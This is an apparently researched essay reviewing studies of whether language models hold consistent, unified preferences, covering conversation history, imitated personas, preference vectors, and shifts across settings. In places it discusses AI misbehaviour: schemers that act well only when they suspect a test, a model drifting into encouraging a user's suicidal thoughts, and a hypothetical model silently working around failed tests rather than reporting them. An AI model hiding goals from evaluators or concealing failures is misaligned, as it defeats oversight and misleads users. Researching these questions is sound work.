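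Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that he found the distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can cause a propensity to behave in a certain way. He agreed about the broken model. He wants to predict what kinds of errors powerful systems will make, and he expects measured trends to predict this better than thought experiments. He conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it.

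A model might always pick the wrong melting point for gallium because it has learned the wrong figure, or because it has a goal of misleading whoever asked. Its bias would be the same in both cases, but giving it the right figure would correct the answer only in the first case. The design of Everitt and colleagues could help separate ability from goals. If a model can fix a certain fault in a program when that is its only job, but leaves the fault in place every time it handles the whole program, lack of skill at the repair can't be the reason. A competing goal could explain the failure, but so could poor planning.

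On the effect of size, Sohl-Dickstein argued that two of the three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. These are the experiment with small networks and a survey in which some of the 15 participants ranked models, animals, people and institutions by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The third setting, the only one that measures language models' errors, gave mixed results. The data do support his firmer claim that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

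One commenter on the critique called the link with difficulty trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes, mistakes add variance, and there is no reason for a wrong goal to show more often on harder tasks. This assumes that mistakes are scattered, but they are often consistent. GPT-4o, for example, repeated the same factual errors across languages and phrasings. It was therefore worth measuring whether errors on hard questions are scattered or consistent, though the answer depends heavily on what models know. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* adds that scattered errors have at least three different causes.

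### Would a wrong goal show up as bias?

A defender of the study in the same discussion argued that scattered errors are some evidence against a single wrong goal. A capable system with the wrong goal would usually identify the action that best serves that goal and have no reason to choose at random, so its failures should be consistent. There are exceptions, since the best strategy in games like rock-paper-scissors is to be unpredictable. The defender also considered the study extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems.

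Deception would be a more serious exception. According to the critique, the study assumes away schemers, meaning models that hide a goal of their own. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want, which would show up as bias. He is right if the test catches the behaviour. But a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would give the right answers there, so its hidden goal would add nothing to the measured bias or variance.

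Most of the tasks also have little to do with what a model favours, because a wrong answer about chemistry doesn't serve any obvious goal. The safety questions are more relevant to a model's preferences. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers in almost every sample. This example isn't typical, because they chose it for having one of the highest variances in the set. The switching suggests that Sonnet 4 had no firm preference on that question, but a model with stable priorities would also switch if it valued the two options almost equally.

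## Do answers agree because the model sees its earlier ones?

A model with no preference between two options can still choose the same one each time if the questions are asked in one conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the input.

### How an arbitrary answer spreads

A model that had no preferences but never contradicted anything already in the conversation would choose at random until its earlier choices settled the answer. It would therefore never produce a cycle, however many outcomes the researchers added.

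In a second conversation, the model's random picks would differ and produce a different ranking, again with no inconsistencies. The two rankings would agree on any given pair only half the time. If each question were asked in a separate conversation, the answers would be no more consistent than coin flips. Researchers can therefore detect such a model by comparing its answers across conversations.

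Real models can do something similar without reasoning about transitivity. They can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, and a list of earlier questions and answers works as a set of examples. Seeing earlier answers can also make later ones worse. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) considers tasks where the user supplies the details over several messages. The model's early guesses stay in the conversation and can pull its final answer away from what the full details support.

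### A personality test with and without a history

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a personality test of 120 statements, such as "You love to daydream". The models rated each statement on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". In one condition, they saw each statement on its own. In the other, all the statements appeared in the same conversation, so the models could see their earlier answers.

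Each model took the test three times, with a change between runs, such as the wording of the options. The researchers counted the statements that received the same score in all three runs. Random answers would match on 4% of statements. With reworded options, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched on 14 of the 120 statements (11.67%) in isolation and on 84 (70.00%) with its history visible. The table gives the percentage of matching statements, first in isolation and then with history.

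| Model | Options reworded | Options reordered | Instructions changed | Statements reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.7 → 70.0 | 11.7 → 59.2 | 25.8 → 20.8 | 71.7 → 60.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.2 → 92.5 | 45.0 → 90.8 | 52.5 → 32.5 | 54.2 → 85.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.2 → 75.8 | 36.7 → 40.8 | 45.8 → 65.8 | 57.5 → 65.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.0 → 34.2 | 24.2 → 43.3 | 25.8 → 32.5 | 28.3 → 65.0 |
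| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 → 45.8 | 8.3 → 25.8 | 39.2 → 16.7 | 55.0 → 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2 → 83.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 | 13.3 → 76.7 | 46.7 → 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.7 → 36.7 | 54.2 → 66.7 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 54.2 → 63.3 |

The researchers also varied the temperature, for 35 comparisons in all. History raised agreement in 26 of them and lowered it in eight. They attribute the failures mostly to small models that are poor at learning from context, but the largest Llama had the biggest fall in the table, when the options were reworded. In that case, its disagreements became more frequent but smaller, as the average gap between runs shrank from 0.52 to 0.44 points.

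The larger Llama models were more consistent even when they couldn't see their earlier answers. Averaged over the five kinds of change, agreement was then 36% for the 8B model, 46% for the 70B and 52% for the 405B. Seeing earlier answers lowered agreement by 4 percentage points for the 8B model and raised it by 27 for the 70B and 2 for the 405B. If tracking earlier answers explained why larger models are more consistent, the gain should have kept growing with size, though this isn't a clean comparison of sizes because the 70B model is a later version.

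The model with random picks would not show these gains either, because it is orderly within a conversation but gains no agreement between conversations, and Sandhan and colleagues measured agreement between separate runs. Their models probably started each run with similar answers, since the statements came in the same order, and the history then kept later answers similar across runs. A visible history could also have raised agreement by making the answers more monotonous, since a model that answers "moderately accurate" to everything agrees with itself perfectly.

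To test whether earlier answers work as examples, the researchers varied how many of its most recent answers GPT-3.5 Turbo could see. The more it could see, the closer its scores came to those with the full history. But the personality profiles with history differed from those in the isolated test, by a great deal for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in particular.

More agreement didn't bring much more accuracy either. When GPT-3.5 Turbo played 32 fictional characters, seeing its earlier answers raised its agreement between runs from 35% to 51%. Its similarity to human ratings of those characters rose only from 67.9 to 68.7, and random answers scored 67.4. Its average error fell somewhat more clearly, from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

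All seven models date from 2022 to 2024, and none reasons at length before answering, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current models.

### The same pattern in people

People can also give orderly answers that depend on an arbitrary starting number, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In one experiment, 90 students heard an unpleasant noise. Each student turned the first three digits of their social security number into a dollar amount (678 became $6.78) and said whether they would listen to the noise again if they were paid that much. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear 100, 300 and 600 seconds of it, with real money at stake.

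Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and students with low numbers asked for $3.55. The order of the questions mattered too.

| Order of questions | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money for longer noise. But the pattern is much weaker in the first answers alone, which students couldn't have based on an earlier one. Students who started with 100 seconds asked for $3.78 and those who started with 600 seconds asked for $5.16, only 37% more for six times the noise. Within the shortest-first group, the price rose by 89% over the same range. Much of the pattern seems to have come from students adjusting their previous answer.

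Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers every earlier choice and accepts transitivity will never violate it. That person's choices may then be transitive because of memory, even if they had no preferences beforehand.

The digits changed the students' prices but not where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The students apparently had a stable ranking but no firm way to convert it into dollars. A personality test also asks for ratings on a scale, and earlier answers can show a model how to use that scale. A forced choice between a horse and a kayak doesn't need a scale, so seeing earlier answers may add less consistency there than it did in the personality test.

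Researchers disagree about how strongly arbitrary numbers affect prices. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the noise experiments and found about half the original effect, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the repeat was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, reports a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, when the number is random. Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 pricing studies found a moderate effect, which was also weaker for random numbers. Social security digits are random in this sense, so the $2.21 gap between the groups may be unusually large. The effect of question order is a separate result that doesn't depend on the digits.

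### Shuffling the questions

If a model's answers depend on what came before, changing the order of the questions should change the answers. Sandhan and colleagues tried three orders: random, grouped by personality trait, and rotating through the traits. The personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B didn't, especially when the questions were grouped by trait.

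Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether three behaviours carry over from one answer to the next: refusing a request, agreeing with the user, and getting facts wrong. They simulated conversations in which neighbouring questions were on similar topics. For refusals, their measure is

carryover = P(refuses after refusing) + P(complies after complying)

The sum of the two repeat rates equals 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. On one set of requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying. They therefore complied 67% of the time after complying, so the sum is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The average over all three behaviours was 1.31, with refusals highest and factual errors lowest.

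Shuffling the topics made the carryover much weaker. Simhi and colleagues conclude that earlier answers have less influence when a conversation switches between subjects. But shuffling also separates similar questions, and a model that refuses one request would tend to refuse a similar one even in a separate conversation.

A further test on Llama 3.1 8B addresses this problem by holding the question fixed and varying only what the model had done just before. Carryover ranged from 1.03 to 1.20. On one set of refusals it was 1.05, compared with 1.59 in the main experiment. The figures come from different selections of models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that similar questions produced a good part of the original effect. In the main experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.40 with refusals left out.

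### Inserting an answer the model never gave

Researchers can also write a false answer into the conversation and see whether the model follows it. Sandhan and colleagues changed all of a model's previous answers to "neither accurate nor inaccurate", an option that models normally chose for two or three of the 120 statements. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then chose it every time. The two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, which the researchers take as a sign of an intrinsic personality. Something other than the history clearly shaped the GPT models' answers, but it could have been a way of answering learned in training.

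Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed only a single word. The study covers 22 open-weight models and 120 subjects, with six yes/no questions about each, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, then asked another about the same subject. The effect of the inserted word is

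coupling = L(after "Yes") − L(after "No")

where L is the log-odds of answering yes to the second question, or ln(P(yes)/P(no)). If a model says yes 62% of the time after an inserted "Yes" and 43% of the time after an inserted "No", the coupling is about 0.8. Because the two conversations are otherwise identical, the inserted word must be the cause.

In 21 of the models, the inserted word changed the probability of a second yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average change was 71 points. Larger models didn't generally respond more strongly. The average change was 17 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6 for the 70B version.

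In 15 of the 19 models with assistant training, inserting "Yes" as the answer to one question made a yes to the second less likely for more than half of the question pairs. This can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby. But one version of Qwen3 4B shifted toward the inserted answer in 12% of pairs when prompted to act as a survey respondent, and in 81% when prompted to act as a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so the model can't simply have been working out which answers were logically compatible.

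Armstrong could also remove most of the effect without deleting the earlier answer. Removing one direction, or pattern, from a model's internal activity left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random direction left most of it. Researchers could use this as a control in long conversations, but it has side effects. Even a gentler version made three models reverse more than a fifth of their answers to questions asked in isolation.

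These were yes/no judgments in a simulated survey. On everyday preferences, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes returned to their usual choice after the researchers inserted the opposite one. A model that only followed its transcript would have kept the inserted choice.

### What a fresh context can't remove

The simplest control is to ask every question in a fresh context, where the model can't see its earlier answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this, so the trend they found cannot come from the model matching what it said earlier in a conversation.

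Tracking earlier answers could still inflate the results of surveys that put many questions in one conversation. The experiments with inserted answers and shuffled questions didn't measure how much seeing earlier answers reduces preference cycles. To find out, researchers could give several sizes of one model the same few hundred forced choices, once in a single conversation and once in separate ones. If the single conversation removed many more cycles from the large models' answers than from the small ones', surveys run that way would exaggerate the effect of model size on consistency.

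Clearing the conversation doesn't undo training, however. If a developer trained a model on thousands of replies that favoured horses over kayaks, the model would pick the horse in every new conversation, even if the developer had chosen the horse arbitrarily. A character learned in training would also persist across conversations. Inserting an answer into the conversation can help show whether a preference was there beforehand, but a model might resist that answer because of either a trained habit or a unified goal.

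## Does the consistency belong to an imitated character?

Clearing the conversation removes a model's earlier answers, but after each reset the model responds as the same default assistant, which may be a character it learned to write.

A network trained only on text predicts which word comes next. After the opening of a conversation between a user and a friendly assistant, the most likely continuation is something a friendly assistant would say. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as role-play. Drawing on janus, it distinguishes the simulator (the network plus the procedure that picks each word) from the characters the simulator produces. A character can appear to have preferences, but according to the paper, the simulator has none.

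They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A model asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without committing to an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the model treats its own character similarly, starting with a range of possible characters and narrowing it as the conversation goes on.

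This explains consistency within a conversation, but Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in a new one. There, a model with a wide range of characters could contradict itself even if each character had perfectly orderly preferences. Suppose it picks one of three characters at random each time:

| Character | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horse | Kayak | $10 |
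| 2 | Kayak | $10 | Horse |
| 3 | $10 | Horse | Kayak |

Two of the three characters prefer the horse to the kayak, two prefer the kayak to the $10, and two prefer the $10 to the horse, so the majority answers form a cycle. If the model answers each question once, its answers form a cycle a third of the time, more often than coin flips would. If training raises the first character's share to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others, the majority answers follow the first character's ranking, and cycles in single answers fall to about 9%. Cycles become rarer because the model imitates one character most of the time, not because any character has become more coherent.

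Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that training narrows the range in roughly this way. Post-training, which uses conversations between a user and an assistant, selects and refines one of the characters the network learned during pre-training on text. They call this character the Assistant. In one version of the idea, each reply the network learns to give is evidence about who is speaking:

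P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

If a careful adviser would give a certain reply 80% of the time and a prankster would give it 20% of the time, training on that reply multiplies the odds of the adviser over the prankster by four. Training on five such replies multiplies the odds by about a thousand.

Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong, but it helps explain some odd results. For example, a model that learned to use archaic bird names also began giving the number of US states as 38, as though the speaker lived in the nineteenth century.

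The imitation account can explain why larger models are more consistent only if it also appeals to competence. A character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know the real boiling point. Similarly, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning but answered no, then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was combining incompatible ideas about how the Assistant answers. A more capable network should make fewer of these mistakes, so its character's preferences would look steadier.

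If the consistency belongs to an imitated character, preferences should change with the character, and each character should be consistent in its own way. Models trained on similar text should also have default characters with similar preferences.

### Seven characters in one model

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured how a model's ranking of tasks changes with its persona. They offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, asked which one it would complete, and fitted a separate utility model for each of seven personas: the default Assistant (no persona prompt), a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist called Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

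The preferences changed a great deal between characters. The highest correlation between any two characters' utilities was 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist. The utilities of the sadist, which the researchers call the evil persona, had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. One of the slacker's favourite tasks was to say whether sharks are mammals, and one of the mathematician's least favourite was to write a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends.

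This fits the first prediction, but the researchers had chosen these six from a larger set because their preferences differed. The persona prompts also describe which tasks each character likes. In the mathematician's prompt, for instance, the character prefers one hard problem to a thousand words of prose. A model with its own goal could also follow such a prompt, as it follows other instructions.

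Testing the second prediction would require counting each character's preference cycles in small and large models. If a large model's slacker is as free of cycles as its Assistant, and both improve with size at the same rate, skill at portraying orderly preferences could explain both trends. Gilg and colleagues' results are only suggestive. They trained a probe on each character's own choices, and the slacker's was the most accurate, so a character created only by a prompt can have quite predictable preferences. But the probe may also have been accurate because short, easy tasks are simple to recognise.

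### How the preference vector works

A persona prompt might make the model rank tasks with a separate internal system, or it might change the inputs to a system that all the characters share. To find out which, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, like those Mazeika and colleagues used, on the default Assistant's choices and then applied it to the other characters. The persona could change the activations that went into the probe, but the probe's weights, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector, stayed the same.

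They tested the probe on tasks it hadn't seen, which avoids the risk of memorised scores that affects Mazeika and colleagues' probes. Its predictions correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867, and at 0.834 when the test tasks came from a topic left out of training entirely.

A probe could do well just by recognising maths problems and learning that the Assistant likes maths. To check for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. This text-only baseline predicted the same utilities less accurately than the main probe, and the gap was wider on topics left out of training. So the main probe seems to pick up more than a task's subject.

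Another comparison used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Gilg and colleagues added a reply that carried out the task and read the probe's score at the end of it. With the default Assistant, harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher on average. With the evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. On the text-only baseline, harmless tasks scored higher with both personas, by 3.23 points with the Assistant and 1.01 with the evil persona. The evil prompt therefore reversed the gap in Gemma's internal scores but not in the encoder's scores for the same text.

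Personas did affect the baseline, though. A prompt to lie reversed its scores for true and false statements. The clean reversal on harmful tasks appeared only in Gemma, and only after a completed reply. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

The result on ordinary task choices is more informative. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its scores should have correlated at roughly −0.146 with the evil persona's utilities. The actual correlation was +0.243, which is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but has the opposite sign. The probe also did better than the correlation between the two characters' preferences would suggest for all 42 combinations of a training character and a different test character.

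The vector can also change choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Switching from subtracting the vector to adding it for a given task raised the default Assistant's chance of choosing that task from about 1% to 99%, and the average chance for the other six characters from about 5% to 95%. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a much smaller effect for the same model.

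But when the researchers removed the vector's direction from Gemma's activations, 98–99% of its choices stayed the same. So the direction is enough to change a choice, but Gemma can also choose without it. In a small trial on Qwen, adding or subtracting the vector had almost no effect, though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences very well.

Transfer was also weaker in one test where the character came from training instead of a prompt. The researchers retrained Qwen to be a sadist, and the default Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. The sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's preferences. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the default model's probe did better than the baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may combine several characters' preferences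 in one shared system, while larger ones keep them more separate.

### Why shared machinery isn't a shared goal

A chess program that plays both sides can use the same routine to score positions for White and for Black, although the two sides have opposite aims. Someone who found the routine would know how the program picks its moves, but couldn't infer that the program favours White.

The preference vector could work similarly. Gemma may represent "good for the current character" in much the same way for every character, while the persona determines which tasks count as good. The vector can also push the evil persona towards harmless tasks, so it doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. For a unified goal, the same outcomes would also have to keep scoring highly when the character changes.

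Gilg and colleagues looked for such a constant preference. They applied probes trained on one of the six prompted characters to another, in all 30 combinations. If Assistant-like preferences underlay every character, the predictions should have shifted towards the Assistant's ranking. In 28 of the 30, they were closer to the ranking of the character used in training. After the researchers statistically removed the preferences of both characters, the remainder most resembled the mathematician's ranking, followed by the Assistant's, which was about level with Aura's and the strategist's.

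They conclude that there is no clear preference independent of the persona. This is evidence against a hidden assistant beneath the characters, at least in Gemma. But the test can only detect a preference that resembles one of seven known rankings of tasks. It would miss a goal that none of the characters expresses, or one that doesn't affect the choice between tasks such as solving an equation and writing a story.

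### Why do different models agree?

Mazeika and colleagues found that models agree more as they get larger, including across model families. Wang and colleagues also found broad agreement among their 20 models. For each of the 190 pairs, they calculated a rank correlation, which averages 0 if the two models' rankings are unrelated.

| What the models ranked | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 types of question | 0.79 |
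| 200 individual questions | 0.63 |
| 9 sectors of work | 0.53 |
| 180 individual work tasks | 0.46 |

Agreement on types is higher partly because each type's score combines 20 questions, so the peculiarities of single questions tend to cancel out. Nearly every model also put the "leisure" questions first, which raises the agreement further. But if models agreed only on that, their average correlation would be just 0.27, so the 0.79 reflects much wider agreement.

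Suppose larger models agree more only because they are less noisy, so that every model has the same underlying ranking plus its own random errors. If aᵢ is the correlation between model i's scores and the shared ranking, the correlation between two models is roughly

rᵢⱼ = aᵢ·aⱼ

With a = 0.6 for weak models and 0.9 for strong ones, two weak models would have a correlation of 0.36, a weak and a strong one 0.54, and two strong ones 0.81. Weak models should therefore agree more with strong models than with one another. On the work tasks, however, Wang and colleagues found that weaker models tended to agree more with other weaker models, and stronger models with other stronger ones. Noise around a single ranking can't produce that pattern, so weak and strong models probably have partly different preferences.

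This could be because preferences emerge with capability, or because weak and strong models had different training, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Imitation could also produce it. Marks and colleagues point out that text about earlier AI systems gets into the training data of later ones and shapes the characters they play. Newer models may therefore resemble one another partly because they were trained on text about the same chatbots.

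Shared training text is the simplest explanation for the overall agreement, and the one Mazeika and colleagues favour. Models trained on similar books, websites and forums would learn similar ideas about what people like. Developers also reward similar behaviour in post-training. The models Wang and colleagues studied preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful and avoided those where it could do harm, as developers train assistants to do. A third possibility is that values converge because more capable systems tend to reach the same priorities by reasoning. All three explanations predict substantial agreement and could make it grow with capability, because the strongest models also tend to share the most data and the most similar training methods.

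Wang and colleagues argue that their models' aversion to tedious work doesn't fit a helpful assistant well. This is a fair objection to the idea that models imitate an ideal assistant, but a weaker objection to the idea that they imitate people in general. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant draws on the people in the training text, and those people often complain about dull work. Marks and colleagues cite Gemini models, which sometimes express extreme distress over difficult programming tasks, although that distress seems to make some of the models perform worse.

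Comparing models before and after post-training would help separate the effect of pre-training text from that of later training. Wang and colleagues had no access to pre-trained versions, but Marks and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids, and stopped just before the result. In one example, the model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the message, it clearly favoured the results that led to preferred tasks, while the same model before post-training usually stayed near 50%.

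So post-training seems to have produced this effect. But the avoided task in the example was helping with mass poisoning, which developers train models to avoid, so post-training may not explain milder preferences, such as one for a horse over a kayak. And the preferences of the character that post-training selected could still have come from text.

### Does it matter who owns the preferences?

The coin flip is also hard to explain on a strict role-play account, because the model was completing the user's message, not the Assistant's reply. Marks and colleagues describe several views that could explain it. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, but the Assistant's traits leak into other text. In another, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Researchers nickname this agent a shoggoth, after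 a fictional monster, and draw the Assistant as its mask.

Some views fall in between. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character a user finds most engaging. The switching would serve a goal that none of the characters has.

Marks and colleagues see some evidence against the strongest shoggoth view. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook file. Such output usually shows no more sign of a consistent goal than a pre-trained model's does. But they remain unsure which view is right.

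Whether a model's priorities belong to the network or to a character it plays may seem unimportant to anyone who has to rely on the model. If the same character appears in every deployment and its priorities govern what the system does, those priorities meet the definition of a unified goal either way. Shanahan and colleagues accept much of this, writing that once role-play can affect the world, for instance through email, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look "a little moot".

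This objection is hard to answer as long as the character stays the same, but it matters whose goal it is when the character changes. A goal that belongs to the Assistant should disappear with it, whereas one that belongs to the network could persist and distort the next character's choices. How reassuring or worrying the imitation account is therefore depends partly on how stable the default character is.

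Gemma's preferences look very stable on ordinary tasks. When Gilg and colleagues gave it the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and measured its preferences again on 200 tasks, the results had a correlation of 0.975 with its preferences without a persona prompt. This is a mild test, because the prompt describes the character that the model plays anyway.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied what makes models leave that character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, averaged the internal activity for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant close to the consultants' end. The roles' positions along it were very similar across models, with correlations above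 0.92.

The researchers then defined an Assistant Axis, which points from the average of the roles towards the default Assistant, and tracked models' positions along it during conversations. Models stayed near the Assistant during programming, how-to questions and other bounded tasks, but moved away when users made emotional disclosures or asked them to reflect on their own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range along the axis made its replies less harmful. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant.

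They also found nearly the same main directions in the pre-trained version of Gemma 2, which supports the idea that post-training builds on characters the network had already learned. But the pre-trained version processed replies written by the assistant-trained model, so the result shows that it can distinguish the characters, but not that it would play the Assistant by default.

Preference surveys mostly consist of short questions with one-letter answers. These resemble the bounded tasks that kept models near the Assistant, so the surveys may make the default character's priorities look steadier than they would be in a long, personal conversation. But a model's tone could also drift far along the axis while its ranking of outcomes stayed the same. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same forced choices at the start of an emotional conversation and again, in a copy of the conversation,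 after the model has drifted. If the ranking changed, the default character's priorities would act like a unified goal only in situations that keep the model near the Assistant.

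## Does the ranking survive a change of question or setting?

Suppose a model can end a programming job by reporting the failed tests in full, mentioning them briefly or working around them silently. The full report scores 3 for candour and 1 for completing the job, the brief mention scores 2 for each, and the silent workaround scores 1 for candour and 3 for completion. The model weights candour at 0.7 and completion at 0.3 when it answers a survey, but reverses these weights when it does the job.

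| Option | Utility in the survey | Utility in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Brief mention | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Silent workaround | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The ranking reverses completely, yet the model's answers are perfectly coherent within each setting. So a test in one format can't distinguish a unified goal from context-dependent values of the kind shard theory describes. Pooling the two sets of answers would also hide the reversal, because the model would seem indifferent between all three options.

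Comparing the two rankings reveals the change but not its size. If w is the weight on candour, the full report scores 4w − 2 higher than the workaround. A fall in w from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore reverses the ranking, as does a fall from 0.7 to 0.3.

### The same choices inside different writing tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' survey, run in five settings. In the neutral setting, a model saw only the two outcomes. In the other four, it chose between them while working on a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, and could reason at some length first. Five models compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each setting.

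The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings in two settings. This is less impressive given that the list included nuclear war and a gift of $1, which almost any set of weights would keep far apart. The finer order changed more. On average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the settings. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

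Trhlik and colleagues also compared exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's, with the utility of "no change" fixed at zero. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat exaggerates the instability, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed, and because a ratio varies widely when its denominator is close to zero. Between two settings, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

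A companion experiment gives a better idea of how much of the variation is noise. Models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce.

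Across all five models, the task altered choices in 31% of tests on the two more factual questions and 40% on the four subjective ones. Facts such as Peru's life expectancy don't depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a Reddit post, so some of the effect is on judgment in general, not on values. But values seem to shift more. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries changed by 1.9 places on the subjective questions and 0.4 on the factual ones.

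The strongest model, Sonnet 4.6, was also among the most sensitive to setting, with 70% of outcomes changing rank significantly, compared with 44% in Llama 3.1 8B. But the average change in rank was about the same, at 2.6 places for Sonnet and 2.7 for Llama. Sonnet's answers may just be less noisy, which would make a shift of the same size easier to detect. If so, its higher percentage may not be evidence against the idea that goals become more unified as models improve.

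When a model argues like a Reddit user while writing a Reddit post, its preferences may have changed, or its guess about what the user wants may have changed. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Principles in the abstract and in particular cases

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' answers to abstract questions about values with their choices in specific cases. For every pair of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, the models chose which should take priority. The specific cases were 3,000 dilemmas by Chiu and colleagues in which an AI system must pick one of two actions. Each action supports certain values, so choosing it counts as a win for them. The researchers ranked the values from each test and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

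In another test, models could also answer that the two values were equal or that it depended. On the abstract questions, they gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have counted all of these answers as preferences.

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings and tried three protocols. For 16 of the models, they could check whether agreement between the rankings rose with capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index.

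| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between rankings | Its correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models | −0.2 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Under forced choice, a model with no firm priority still has to pick one, and that answer counts as much as a firm one. Allowing neutral answers filters out many of these weak comparisons, which raised the agreement for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. If more capable models are better at recognising when they have no firm answer, the filter will help them most, and agreement will rise with capability. When models can also decline the dilemmas, some models decline nearly all of them. Their few remaining choices then give a poor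 ranking, and the trend disappears.

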